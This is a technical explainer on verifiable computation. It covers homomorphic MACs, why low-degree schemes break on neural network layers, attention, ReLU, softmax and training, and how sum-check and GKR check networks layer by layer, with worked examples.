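The argument about roots also applies here. A wrong result passes for at most two values of α, so a server that makes Q attempts succeeds with probability at most about 2Q/p. With a 160-bit p, the probability that any of a billion attempts succeeds is less than 1 in 10³⁸. The full bound adds the server's chance of exploiting a pattern in the pseudorandom numbers, which it sees only as exponents. That chance is negligible if the decision linear assumption, a standard assumption about pairing groups, holds. A successful attack would be much more likely to come from a weakness in the group than from a lucky guess.

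### What the scheme costs

Backes and colleagues measured their scheme at two levels of security. At n bits of security, the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps.

| | 80-bit security | 128-bit security |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging one value | 0.24 ms | 1.34 ms |
| Verifying one result, after preparation | 1.06 ms | 8.79 ms |
| Size of the proof | 0.21 kB | 0.59 kB |

The millisecond check is for the 80-bit version, which cryptographers no longer consider strong enough for new systems. At 128 bits, the usual minimum today, a check takes nearly nine milliseconds on 2013 hardware. Both are fast enough for almost any purpose, and neither time depends on how many inputs the function has.

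The time saved depends on how often the client uses a function. Suppose a function takes the client ten seconds to compute, and the client runs it on a new dataset every day. Computing it directly would take about an hour over a year. With the scheme, the client needs roughly ten seconds for preparation and then about three seconds in total for all 365 checks.

That comparison leaves out tagging, the client's slowest step. Tagging a million values at 128 bits takes about 22 minutes, so the scheme isn't worth using just to avoid computing one variance. The client could compute that variance itself in less than a second, since it takes only a few million additions and multiplications, each well under a microsecond.

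Tagging is easier to justify when the data arrive slowly. A heart monitor, for example, might have a minute to tag each reading but no room to store a year of them. Tagging also makes sense if the client will run many computations on the same data, or if the function is much larger than its input. A formula that combines every pair among 100,000 values has about five billion terms, but the client only has to tag the 100,000 values, which takes a little over two minutes.

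The scheme adds much more work for the server than for the client. Each time the server multiplies two tagged values, it must compute a pairing, which takes about a millisecond, whereas the multiplication alone would take a fraction of a microsecond. Those steps therefore require thousands of times more work. That may be acceptable for a table of medical readings, but it is far too much for a computation that already fills a data centre.

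### What it can compute

Degree 2 is enough for many common statistics, including averages, variances, covariances, correlations, least-squares regression lines and the squared distance between two vectors. It is also enough for some of the routine work around machine learning, such as computing the mean and variance used to rescale a dataset, or the mean squared error of a set of predictions (if someone trusted has tagged the predictions).

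Most of these formulas also contain a division or a square root, which an arithmetic circuit doesn't have, so the client does those steps itself at the end. To get the variance of n numbers, for example, it asks the server for n times the sum of their squares, minus the square of their sum. For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, this is 3 × 101 − 15² = 78. Dividing by n² = 9 gives the variance, about 8.67. Decimal measurements have to be scaled up to whole numbers first, and p has to be large enough that no total reaches it.

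A correlation coefficient requires three such results: the covariance of the two variables and the variance of each, all multiplied by n². The coefficient is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. The server can't prove that product directly because it has degree 4 in the original data, but it can prove the three results separately for the client to combine.

This trick works only if the client can compute everything it needs from a few degree-2 polynomials in the data. Skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, depends on the sum of the cubes, which has degree 3. The scheme can't check that sum unless the client also tags the square of every value when it uploads the data. The computation in a neural network has a far higher degree.

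### High-degree polynomials

The pairing limits the degree to 2. Catalano and Fiore's tags work at any degree as long as the server can handle their length, and the prepared formula in a and b would also work at higher degrees, with more coefficients. Other schemes reach much higher degrees efficiently by accepting other restrictions.

*Verifiable Delegation of Computation over Large Datasets* (Benabbas, Gennaro and Vahlis, 2011), which predates Catalano and Fiore's work, considers a client that uploads a very large polynomial P and later asks for its value at various points x. The paper's example is a polynomial fitted to a large number of experimental measurements, which the client then uses to make predictions.

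The client keeps a secret number a and assigns a pseudorandom number rᵢ to each coefficient cᵢ of a polynomial P. It stores the coefficients on the server together with the group elements g^(acᵢ + rᵢ). When the client asks for P(x), the server returns y = P(x) and combines the group elements into t = g^(aP(x) + R(x)), where R is the polynomial whose coefficients are the rᵢ. The client accepts if t = g^(ay + R(x)).

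Computing R(x) looks like just as much work as computing P(x), since the two polynomials have the same degree. Benabbas and colleagues avoid this with pseudorandom numbers for which a party with the key can add up the whole series at once. In their fastest version, rᵢ = k₀k₁ⁱ for two secret numbers k₀ and k₁. R(x) is then a geometric series, and the usual formula gives its sum:

R(x) = k₀((k₁x)^(d+1) − 1)/(k₁x − 1)

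For example, let P(x) = 1 + 5x + x², with a = 10, k₀ = 3 and k₁ = 2. The pseudorandom numbers are 3, 6 and 12, so the exponents stored on the server are 13, 56 and 22 (reduction modulo p makes no difference here). At x = 4, the server returns y = 37 and combines the exponents into 13 + 56 × 4 + 22 × 16 = 589. The client computes R(4) = 3 × (8³ − 1)/7 = 219 from the formula and checks that 10 × 37 + 219 = 589. If P had a million coefficients, evaluating the formula would take only a few dozen multiplications.

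After that, the client completes the check with a single exponentiation in the group. A second version relies on decisional Diffie–Hellman, a weaker and better-studied assumption, but the number of exponentiations grows with the logarithm of the number of coefficients.

This scheme can reach such high degrees because the client knows x. The server can raise a known number to any power, and it never has to multiply two tagged values. P(x) may have degree one million in x, but it has degree 1 in the coefficients, which are the only tagged values. The client gives up some flexibility in return. It can ask for the value of P at any point, but not for the variance of the coefficients, which would require squaring them.

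Checking polynomial evaluations has some uses beyond prediction. A client can encode a text as a polynomial that equals zero at every word it contains. To find out whether a word occurs, the client asks the server for the polynomial's value at that word and checks the proof. It can also test whether the server still holds a large file by treating the file's blocks as coefficients and asking for the polynomial's value at a random point.

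The polynomial scheme of Benabbas and colleagues also stays secure if a cheating server learns whether the client accepted its answers. With the earlier general-purpose scheme of Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, the client must then repeat its computationally intensive preparation. Keeping the outcome secret is hard in practice, since a client that rejects an answer will probably complain or stop paying.

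### Public checking and encrypted data

All of these schemes require the verifier to hold a secret key, so a client can't use them to convince a court. In *Publicly Verifiable Delegation of Large Polynomials and Matrix Computations, with Applications*, Fiore and Gennaro (2012) remove this requirement, but only for evaluating high-degree polynomials and multiplying matrices. Their scheme therefore doesn't replace a MAC that works for any statistic of degree 2.

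In the scheme of Backes and colleagues, the server also sees the data. *Efficiently Verifiable Computation on Encrypted Data* (Fiore, Gennaro and Pastro, 2014) shows how a client can store an encrypted dataset, ask for statistics and check the encrypted results before decrypting them. Its efficient schemes cover linear combinations, high-degree polynomials in one variable and quadratic polynomials in many variables.

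Encryption turns each value into polynomials with thousands of coefficients, and tagging every coefficient would multiply the work by about 10,000. Fiore and colleagues avoid this by compressing each ciphertext, the encrypted form of a value, into a single number. They do this by evaluating its polynomials at a secret random point. Like the lines in Catalano and Fiore's scheme, these numbers can be added and multiplied to match the same operations on the ciphertexts. The client tags only the compressed number, which takes about as much work as tagging unencrypted data. Two different ciphertexts are very unlikely to give the same number, for the same reason that Freivalds' check rarely misses an error.

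This method works with a restricted form of one encryption scheme. Practical systems for computing on encrypted data use extra operations for speed, such as shrinking a ciphertext after each multiplication or moving values within it. These operations are not plain additions and multiplications of ciphertexts, so the compressed numbers no longer match the ciphertexts afterward.

### Schemes for any computation

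Gennaro and Wichs's 2012 scheme has no limit on degree. It works on bits, and the tag for each bit is a list of ciphertexts. Half of them encrypt the bit, and the rest are decoys that encrypt 0 whatever the bit is. The client generates the decoys' randomness from its key so that it can recreate them later. The positions of the decoys are secret, and the server can't tell the two kinds of ciphertext apart.

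The server runs the computation on the encrypted data once for each position in the list. The client recreates the decoys, runs the same computation on them and compares the results with what the server returned. It then decrypts the other positions and checks that they all contain the claimed answer. To change the answer without being caught, the server has to alter every real position and no decoy. With eight positions there are 70 ways to place four decoys, so a random guess succeeds one time in 70. With 128 positions the chance is below 10⁻³⁶.

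The scheme is a homomorphic MAC that works for any function, and its tag stays short however long the computation is. In this basic form, though, it saves the client no time, because the client has to run the whole computation on the decoys under encryption, which takes far longer than running it on the plain data.

In the published version, Gennaro and Wichs (2013) describe their scheme as the secret-key counterpart of a fully homomorphic signature, which nobody had yet built. With such a signature, the data owner signs the data with a private key, the server uses the signatures on the inputs to compute a signature on the result, and anyone can check that signature with the owner's public key. Earlier homomorphic signatures handled only linear functions and low-degree polynomials.

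*Leveled Fully Homomorphic Signatures from Standard Lattices* (Gorbunov, Vaikuntanathan and Wichs, 2017, first presented in 2015) came close to solving the problem. Its scheme is "leveled", meaning that the signatures work for any circuit up to a maximum depth (number of layers) that the signer fixes in advance. The signature on a result gets longer as this maximum depth increases, but not as the dataset or the number of operations grows. The scheme's security depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers expect these problems to remain hard for quantum computers. A large quantum computer would break the faster schemes, which depend on groups and pairings.

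This approach is also slow, because the server has to replace each operation on a number with operations on large matrices, and nobody has made it fast enough for a large workload. But the signer has nothing more to do after signing the data, and a regulator or a customer can check the result without trusting anyone with a secret key.

### Recent work

Since then, cryptographers have extended Catalano and Fiore's design to data from several users, each with their own key. Others have tried to do without the finite field, since most real data are not whole numbers. A MAC published in 2025 works directly over the real numbers, and each verification takes 7.37 microseconds on average when the verifier checks many values together. It is meant for cases where an untrusted party stores someone else's data and supplies them, encrypted, for analysis. Compared with the best earlier method for this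 task, it cuts both proof size and proof generation time by a factor of more than 10,000. But it shows only that the data going into the analysis are authentic, not that the server analyses them correctly.

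## Where a neural network breaks the low-degree schemes

The scheme of Backes and colleagues can check any polynomial of degree at most 2 in the tagged data. A neural network combines matrix products, which have low degree, with operations that raise the degree quickly or are not polynomials. The calculations below cover one network operation at a time and use the timings for 80-bit security, the faster of the scheme's two versions.

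### One linear layer

If the client knows the weight matrix W of a basic layer, the entries of W are constants, and each output is a weighted sum of the entries of the input x, such as 3x₁ + 5x₂. This sum has degree 1, so the scheme can check it.

But each output is a separate function and needs its own proof. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, tagging the inputs takes about 1 second (4,096 × 0.24 ms) and verifying the outputs takes about 4.3 seconds (4,096 × 1.06 ms). At 128-bit security, these times rise to 5.5 and 36 seconds. The client could do the layer's 16.8 million multiplications itself in about 4 milliseconds.

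The scheme is worth using when many inputs yield one output. The variance of a million readings is a single number, so it needs only one check. A neural network layer returns about as many numbers as it takes in, so it needs about as many checks as it has inputs.

Batching the outputs solves part of this problem. The client waits until the server has sent all 4,096 results, picks a random multiplier for each, and asks for a proof of the weighted total. If any result is wrong, the total is almost certainly wrong. The client combines its prepared formulas with the same multipliers, so it needs only one check and about 12,000 multiplications, which take a couple of milliseconds.

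Tagging still takes a second, and batching many inputs doesn't reduce that, because every new value needs a new tag. Each tag takes 0.24 ms to make and saves the client 4,096 multiplications, which would have taken about a microsecond. The layer would need around a million outputs for tagging to save time.

A client that still has x also doesn't need tags. It picks a secret random vector c, computes cW once, and then checks whether (cW)x = c·y for each answer y, which takes 8,192 multiplications per answer. This is Freivalds' check with cW computed in advance. Tags are useful only to a client that has deleted x, and few clients need to delete it because it is only 4,096 numbers.

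If the provider keeps its weights secret, someone has to tag them as well, and each output becomes a sum of products of two tagged values. The scheme still allows this, since the degree is only 2. But tagging the 16.8 million weights takes over an hour, and the server then needs a pairing for each of them. At a millisecond per pairing, multiplying one matrix by one vector would take 4.7 hours. For a model with 13 billion weights, tagging alone would take 36 days.

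The next layer has its own tagged weights, so its outputs contain products of a second-layer weight, a first-layer weight and an input. These products have degree 3, so with secret weights the scheme fails at the second matrix.

### Attention

A stack of linear layers with known weights never breaks a low-degree scheme, because it is equivalent to a single matrix and so has degree 1 in the input. For the same reason, it can't compute anything that one linear layer couldn't. Transformers can compute more because they multiply input-dependent values together, which raises the degree.

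Suppose each token is a single number, the tokens are 2 and 3, and all the weights are 1. To process the second token, attention multiplies its query, 3, by the keys 2 and 3 to get the scores 6 and 9. Without softmax, it multiplies the values 2 and 3 by these scores and adds the results, so the output is 6 × 2 + 9 × 3 = 39. For tokens x₁ and x₂, the scores are x₁x₂ and x₂², and the output is x₁²x₂ + x₂³.

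The scheme can check the scores, which have degree 2, but not the output, which has degree 3. The pairing that multiplies a query by a key puts the result in the second group, where the server can't multiply it by a value. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, analyse this kind of attention for vectors of any size. One layer always has degree 3 in its input, and a stack of l layers has degree 3ˡ.

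The client could get around the limit by checking the scores, tagging them as new data and sending them back. With a 1,024-token prompt, where each token attends to itself and the tokens before it, each attention head (one of the many attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel) produces 524,800 scores. Tagging the scores from one head takes about two minutes. If the queries and keys have 128 entries each, the client could compute the same scores itself in about 16 milliseconds.

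The other main part of a transformer block is a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. According to *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), modern transformers use gated layers here. A gated layer multiplies the token by two different matrices, applies an activation function to one of the results, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. Without the activation function, each output is a quadratic polynomial in the input. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) reports that gated layers without an activation function perform about as well as those with one. Such a layer would work with the degree-2 scheme on its own, but it fails in a transformer because its input has already been through attention.

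### What depth does to a tag

Without softmax, normalisation and activations, a transformer consists entirely of additions and multiplications. In each block, attention triples the polynomial degree and the gated layer doubles it, so the degree grows by a factor of 6. Catalano and Fiore's first scheme allows any degree d, but its tag has d + 1 coefficients, each taking 16 bytes with a 128-bit p.

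| Blocks | Degree | Tag for one output number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 112 bytes |
| 2 | 36 | 592 bytes |
| 5 | 7,776 | 124 kilobytes |
| 10 | 6.0 × 10⁷ | 970 megabytes |
| 20 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 58 petabytes |
| 32 | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ bytes |

Storing the tag for one output of a 32-block model would take more than 100 trillion one-terabyte drives. Compressing the tag into a single group element, as in Catalano and Fiore's second scheme, doesn't help. The client would first have to publish about 8 × 10²⁴ group elements, one for each power of α, and the server would still have to compute all the coefficients before compressing them.

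Soundness is much less of a problem. A forger's chance of success is at most about d/p per attempt. With d = 8 × 10²⁴, that is around 2 in 10¹⁴ for a 128-bit p and less than 1 in 10⁵² for a 256-bit p. Each bit added to p halves this bound and lengthens each coefficient by only one bit, so it is easy to make p large enough. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, however, the degree would exceed p at the 24th block, and the bound would give no protection.

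A polynomial of very high degree can take few multiplications to compute. Squaring a number 83 times, for example, gives a polynomial of degree 2⁸³, about 10²⁵. Methods for computing on encrypted data benefit from this. *Efficient Ranking, Order Statistics, and Sorting under CKKS* (2024) uses an algorithm that evaluates a polynomial of degree d with only about √d multiplications between encrypted values. But the tags in these MACs grow with the degree, however few multiplications the server needs.

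Practical homomorphic authentication appears to have reached neural networks of only two layers. *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* (Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues, 2022) presents VERITAS, a library that lets a client check computations on its encrypted data. The client puts the authentication data inside the encryption, either as secret challenge values mixed with copies of the data or as a polynomial to test at a secret point. For a two-layer image recognition network, this less than doubled the work of both client and server compared with running the same network under encryption without authentication, which is already far slower than running it on plain data.

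### ReLU and comparison

Activation functions are harder to handle than depth. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so a polynomial equal to it would have infinitely many roots. Only the zero polynomial has infinitely many roots, so no polynomial equals ReLU on the real numbers.

In a finite field, every function is a polynomial. As *Polynomial expressions of p-ary auction functions* (2017) states, any function over the integers modulo p matches exactly one polynomial whose degree in each variable is at most p − 1. With p = 7, let 0, 1, 2 and 3 stand for themselves and let 4, 5 and 6 stand for −3, −2 and −1. ReLU is then

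x⁶ + 6x⁴ + 4x² + 4x

At x = 2, this is 64 + 96 + 16 + 8 = 184, which is 2 modulo 7. At x = 5, which stands for −2, it is 19,495, which is 0 modulo 7.

The degree here is 6, the maximum for p = 7. ReLU has the maximum degree, p − 1, for every odd prime p. The coefficient of x^(p−1) is minus the sum of the function's values, and ReLU's nonzero values are 1, 2 and so on up to (p − 1)/2. The coefficient is therefore 1/8 modulo p, which is never zero.

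At this degree, the MAC is no longer secure and its tags are no longer short. In the example with p = 97, the honest tag was 12 + 88x + 30x². If the client accepts tags of degree 96, the server can add 1 − x⁹⁶ to it. By Fermat's little theorem, x⁹⁶ equals 1 for every x except 0, so the addition never changes the tag's value at α. At x = 0, it changes the result from 12 to 13. The forgery always works, and a larger p doesn't prevent it because the degree of ReLU rises with p.

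Comparing two numbers leads to the same difficulty. Iliashenko and Zucca (2021) point out in *Faster homomorphic comparison operations for BGV and BFV* that, for y between 0 and p − 1, testing whether 0 < y is the same as testing whether y is nonzero. The polynomial for that test is y^(p−1), so a polynomial that compares any two such numbers must have degree at least p − 1. They compare large encrypted numbers by splitting them into small digits and comparing the digits.

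The polynomial only has to match ReLU on inputs that can occur. If every input is an 8-bit integer from −128 to 127, a polynomial of degree 255 can match ReLU at all 256 values, even when p is much larger. But the degree roughly doubles with every extra bit, and the sums inside a network are longer than 8 bits. A sum of 4,096 products of 8-bit numbers has about 134 million possible values, so the polynomial needs a degree of about 134 million. *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) identifies this exponential growth as the main weakness of exact polynomial methods for encrypted data.

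If the server could supply a tagged sign bit s for each number x (1 if x is negative, 0 otherwise), ReLU would be (1 − s)x, which has degree 2. But s depends on a value in the middle of the computation, so the client hasn't tagged it, and the server has no key to tag it with. Computing s from tagged values again takes a high-degree polynomial. Gennaro and Wichs's scheme works on bits, so the sign is available directly, but the scheme has to run the whole network under fully homomorphic encryption.

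### Approximating the corner

Neural networks tolerate small errors, so an approximate ReLU might be enough. But polynomials are smooth, so they cannot exactly match ReLU's corner at zero. ReLU is half of x + |x|, so approximating it reduces to approximating |x|. Sergei Bernstein established how fast the smallest possible error shrinks as the polynomial's degree grows, a result that *Extremal Polynomials and Entire Functions of Exponential Type* (2018) takes as its starting point. On the interval from −1 to 1, the error at degree n is close to 0.28/n for |x|, and therefore about 0.14/n for ReLU.

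Limiting the error to 1/256, or 8-bit accuracy, takes a polynomial of degree about 36. Each extra bit doubles the degree, so 16-bit accuracy takes a degree of about 9,200. A smooth function needs a much lower degree. For example, the degree-5 Taylor polynomial for eˣ is accurate to 1/256 on the same interval.

Some networks use a smooth activation such as GELU, a rounded version of ReLU, which lowers the degree if the inputs stay close to zero. Over a wide range, the rounded part is only a small fraction of the interval, so GELU is much like ReLU and needs a similarly high degree.

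A degree of 36 is small for one layer, but degrees multiply with depth. In a transformer that uses ReLU in its feed-forward layers, each block would multiply the degree by 3 × 36 = 108. After 19 blocks the degree would exceed a 128-bit p, and soundness does become a limit there. Well before that, the tag would have become too long to use.

The approximation also works only on its chosen interval. Outside it, a high-degree polynomial soon takes very large values, so someone has to guarantee that every input to the activation stays within range. Comparisons pose a further problem because they jump from 0 to 1, and no continuous curve can be accurate right at the jump. A higher degree lets the polynomial distinguish closer numbers, but it still fails when they are nearly equal.

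Fractions also require a larger field. A client can store 0.5 as 128 by multiplying everything by 2⁸. Squaring that gives 16,384, which the client must divide by 2¹⁶ to get 0.25. Each further multiplication adds another 8 bits, so a polynomial of degree 36 needs numbers of about 288 bits. Ordinary software rounds away the extra digits, but rounding is another step that no low-degree polynomial can compute.

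Other methods share this difficulty with homomorphic MACs. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues describe non-linear activations as complex and inefficient to encode in most existing verifiable computing systems.

### Softmax and division

The degree calculation for transformers left out softmax, which turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Roheda, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold*, proved that this step can't be part of a polynomial model. If a softmax attention layer does equal a polynomial, that polynomial has degree at most 1, as happens when every token gets the same weight regardless of the input.

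Softmax attention computes an average of values that are linear in the input. An average is never larger than the largest value, so doubling a large input can roughly double the output but not quadruple it. A polynomial of degree 2 or more eventually grows faster than that, so softmax attention can't be one. The same argument holds for any rule that gives tokens nonnegative weights adding up to 1, whether or not it uses an exponential, and this includes many of the substitutes for softmax that take less computation.

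*Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) describes one such substitute. Its attention layer replaces the exponential with a fourth power, which is a polynomial, but then divides each weight by the sum of the weights. Each score has degree 2 in the input, so its fourth power has degree 8. Multiplying by a value then gives a fraction with a numerator of degree 9 and a denominator of degree 8.

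Division in a finite field doesn't give the quotient used in a neural network. Modulo 97, 1 divided by 5 is 39, which can't replace a weight of 0.2 in the network. Field division also has a high degree, since dividing by y modulo a prime p means multiplying by y^(p−2).

For a variance, the client avoided the problem by asking for the numerator and doing the division itself. It could also do the last operation in a network itself, such as picking the token with the highest score. But in the middle of a network, the server would have to keep every value as a fraction. Each token has its own denominator, so adding the fractions for 1,024 tokens requires a common denominator of degree 8 × 1,024 = 8,192, after only one layer. Normalisation is harder still because it requires a square root as well as a division.

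Roheda and colleagues' solution is to replace attention with layers that multiply pairs of values and don't average. Their image generator performs about as well as comparable transformers, so low-degree layers can make a good model. But a stack of L such layers has degree 2ᴸ, so two layers already exceed the degree-2 limit.

### Training

When a model answers prompts, its weights are constants. In training, every update changes them, so the weights become polynomials in the training data. Take the smallest possible model, which predicts wx from an input x with a single weight w. If the target is t and the error is (wx − t)², one training step replaces w with

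w − 2ηx(wx − t)

where η is a small constant, the learning rate. If the starting weight is public, the new weight has degree 2 in x and t, and the scheme can check it. The next step multiplies this weight by the square of a new input, which gives degree 4, so the scheme fails at the second update. After T steps the degree is 2T.

The degree grows much faster when a model has layers. In a model with only two weights, applied one after the other with no activation function, the prediction is w₂w₁x, and the update to w₁ contains the term w₂²w₁x². All three weight factors are polynomials in the earlier data, so each step triples the degree and adds 2. The degree is 2, 8 and 26 after the first three steps, and 3ᵀ − 1 after T steps. After 1,000 steps it is about 10⁴⁷⁷.

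Preparing the check in advance doesn't help with a one-off run, because the preparation takes at least as much work as the run itself. For the 90-day run on 30,000 chips, the verifier would need a similar cluster for at least as long. It could use that cluster to repeat the run and compare the results, without any tags.

Training repeats the same step many times, so the verifier could prepare one check and reuse it for every step. But to keep the degree from growing, someone with the key would have to check the new weights after each step and tag them before the next. With a billion weights, tagging on one processor would take 2.8 days per step, or 76 years for a run of 10,000 steps.

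### The key holder's job

A regulator that sees neither the data nor the program would need a neutral device to hold the key, and that device would have to do a lot of work.

Suppose the developer trains on 10 trillion tokens and the device tags each one as a single number. The tagging would take 76 years on one processor, or about four weeks on 1,000, which is feasible for a large data centre. But to check the result, the device must also run the training program on the pseudorandom numbers, so it would need about as much computing power as the cluster it was checking. Both sides would have to trust this second cluster with the program and the key, and if they did, they could have it repeat the training instead.

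VERITAS, like the general-purpose scheme of Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, depends on hiding from the server whether the client accepted a result. Chatel and colleagues suggest that clients send a constant number of requests at regular intervals, including dummy ones. That wouldn't be enough for a regulator, because the developer would learn from a fine that the check had failed.

The table sets out how the degree-2 scheme performs on each part of an AI job.

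| Requirement | What the scheme faces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, known weights | Degree 1, one proof per output | Works, but takes over 1,000 times longer than computing the layer locally, or about 250 times with batching |
| Linear layer, secret weights | Degree 2, with a tag on every weight | Works for one layer, fails at the second |
| Attention without softmax | Degree 3 | Fails when the scores multiply the values |
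| 32 blocks of additions and multiplications | Degree 8 × 10²⁴ | Fails, as do Catalano and Fiore's schemes |
| ReLU | Degree p − 1 if exact, about 36 for 8-bit accuracy | Fails |
| Softmax and normalisation | Not polynomials | Fails, unless the client does the last division itself |
| One-off training run | Degree grows at every step, and preparation takes as much work as the run | Fails, and would save nothing at any degree |
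| Check by a regulator | Key holder must tag the data and know f | Needs a trusted device about as powerful as the developer's cluster |

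## Checking a network one layer at a time

The degree of a neural network grows so fast because each layer's output is a polynomial in the previous layer's output. A verifier can avoid this growth by checking each layer separately. For example, the claim that a layer's outputs are the squares of its inputs has degree 2, however deep the layer is.

In the simplest method, the prover would send the values in every layer so that the verifier could check each step, but the verifier would then have to download and process them all. The protocols below let the verifier check most layers without seeing their values.

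### Two meanings of "low degree"

In the homomorphic MAC schemes, the variables of the polynomial are the data, so its degree depends on everything the server has done to the data. In layer-by-layer protocols, the variables are positions within a layer, and the data only determine the coefficients.

Suppose a layer holds the numbers 0, 1, 3 and 6, at positions labeled in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11. If x and y are the two digits of a position, the polynomial 2xy + 3x + y equals the number at that position. For example, at position 11 it equals 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. It is the only polynomial with degree at most 1 in each variable that does this, and it is called the multilinear extension of the list. A layer with a million numbers needs 20 variables, and one with a billion needs 30.

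The extension has degree at most 1 in each variable, however the numbers were computed. The 6 might be the value of a polynomial of degree 10²⁴ in the network's input, but the extension depends only on the number 6, so the degree of the whole network does not affect the extension's degree.

The extension also has values at points that are not positions. Modulo 97, it equals 92 at x = 5, y = 7. If the prover changes the 6 to a 7, the extension becomes 3xy + 3x + y, which equals 30 at the same point. The two polynomials agree only at the 193 of 9,409 possible points where x or y is zero. Checking one random point is therefore very likely to catch a wrong number anywhere in the layer, provided the verifier can find out the correct value there.

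### The sum-check protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised sum-check in 1990. It checks the claimed sum of a polynomial g over every combination of 0s and 1s for its variables. Thirty variables have about a billion combinations.

In the first round, the prover sums g over all the variables except the first and sends the resulting polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. It then replaces the first variable with a random number, which leaves a claim about a sum with one fewer variable. After the last round, the verifier computes g itself at the point made up of its random numbers.

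Take g = 2xy + 3x + y again, with p = 97. Its four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the correct total is 10.

1. The prover claims a total of 10 and sends g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 8x + 1.
2. The verifier checks that 1 + 9 = 10. It picks the random number 5, where 8x + 1 equals 41. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 41.
3. The prover sends g(5, y) = 11y + 15.
4. The verifier checks that 15 + 26 = 41. It picks the random number 7, where 11y + 15 equals 92.
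5. The verifier computes g(5, 7) = 70 + 15 + 7 = 92. The values match, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover claims 11 instead. It can't send 8x + 1, which gives a total of 10, but it can pass the first check by sending 9x + 1. At x = 5 this equals 46 instead of 41, so the prover now has to justify another false total. It can send 16y + 15, since 15 + 31 = 46. At y = 7 this equals 127, which is 30 modulo 97. The verifier computes 92, so it rejects the claim.

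The prover would have gone undetected only if the verifier had picked 0 in one of the rounds, because its false messages agree with the honest ones only there. The MIT lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) prove that with m variables and degree at most d in each, the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most md/p. Here that bound is 2/97, or about 2%. With 30 variables, degree 3 and p = 2⁶¹ − 1, it is about 4 in 10¹⁷.

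The verifier must also reject any message whose degree is too high. Otherwise the prover could raise the total to 11 by adding 1 − x⁹⁶ to its honest first message, as in the forgery against the MAC.

The verifier only has to check one short message per variable and evaluate g once. The prover has to add up all the terms, but Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, notes that the number of terms halves in every round. Over the whole protocol, the prover handles only about twice as many terms as the original sum contains.

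### Passing a claim from layer to layer

In the example, the verifier could do the last step because it had a formula for g. In a neural network, g depends on a layer's values, which the verifier hasn't seen. GKR, the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, solves this by turning the last step of one sum-check into the claim that the next one checks.

Suppose an activation function squares the numbers 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the next layer holds 0, 1, 9 and 36. The extension of the squares is 26xy + 9x + y. At (5, 7) it equals 962, which is 89 modulo 97, so the prover claims 89. The verifier can't check this by squaring 92, the old extension's value at the same point, because 92² is 25 modulo 97. The square of the old extension matches the new extension at the four original positions but generally not elsewhere.

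However, the value of an extension at any point is a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer. At (5, 7), the weights are (1 − 5)(1 − 7) = 24, (1 − 5) × 7 = −28, 5 × (1 − 7) = −30 and 5 × 7 = 35. The claim is therefore

24 × 0² − 28 × 1² − 30 × 3² + 35 × 6² = 962

This is a sum over all positions, so sum-check applies. Each term is a weight, which has degree 1 in each position variable, times the square of the old extension, which has degree 2, so the messages have degree 3. At the end, the verifier can compute the weight itself, but the prover must supply the value of the old extension at a new random point. That value becomes the claim about the earlier layer.

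GKR does this for any layered circuit, working back from the output to the input. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer before, and a pair of wiring polynomials encodes which two. Sum-check reduces a claim about one layer to two claims about the layer before, each at a random point, with one point for each input of a gate. To keep the number of claims from doubling at every layer, the prover describes how the extension varies along the line through the two points, and the verifier continues with one random point on that line. At the input layer, the verifier evaluates the extension itself, because it has the input.

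The output of 32 stacked squaring layers is a polynomial of degree 2³² in the input, but checking the squarings one layer at a time takes 32 sum-checks of degree 3. The chances of missing an error add up over the layers. If a network needed 1,000 sum-checks, each with 40 rounds of degree 3, a false result would pass with probability about 5 in 10¹⁴ for p = 2⁶¹ − 1.

The prover's overhead was the main obstacle in practice. According to Thaler, a naive GKR prover for a circuit with S gates takes time proportional to at least S³. Earlier work had reduced this to S log S, and his method reduces it to S for circuits with regular wiring. His prover ran 200 to 250 times faster than the previous implementation and took less than 10 times as long as a program that only evaluated the circuit. If the wiring is irregular, the verifier must first process the whole circuit once, but when the same circuit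 runs on many inputs, the verifier has to process only one copy.

### Matrix products

Thaler also gives a protocol for matrix products that doesn't break them into individual additions and multiplications. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its extension is 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy, where x is the row and y the column.

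The verifier picks the point (2, 3), where this extension equals 100, or 3 modulo 97. It can check that value without knowing every entry of the product. Row 2 of the extended A is −1 times the first row plus 2 times the second, which gives (5, 6). Column 3 of the extended B is −2 times the first column plus 3 times the second, which gives (8, 10). Multiplying these entry by entry and adding the results gives 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100.

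For larger matrices, sum-check verifies this last sum. In the example, the sum has one variable, k, and the prover sends the polynomial (5 + k)(8 + 2k). This equals 40 at k = 0 and 60 at k = 1, which add up to 100. If the verifier picks k = 4, the polynomial equals 9 × 16, where 9 should be the extension of A at (2, 4) and 16 the extension of B at (4, 3). In a neural network, A could hold the weights, which the verifier knows, and B the values from the layer before. The verifier then checks the 9 itself, and the next claim to verify is that the extension of B at (4, 3) is 16.

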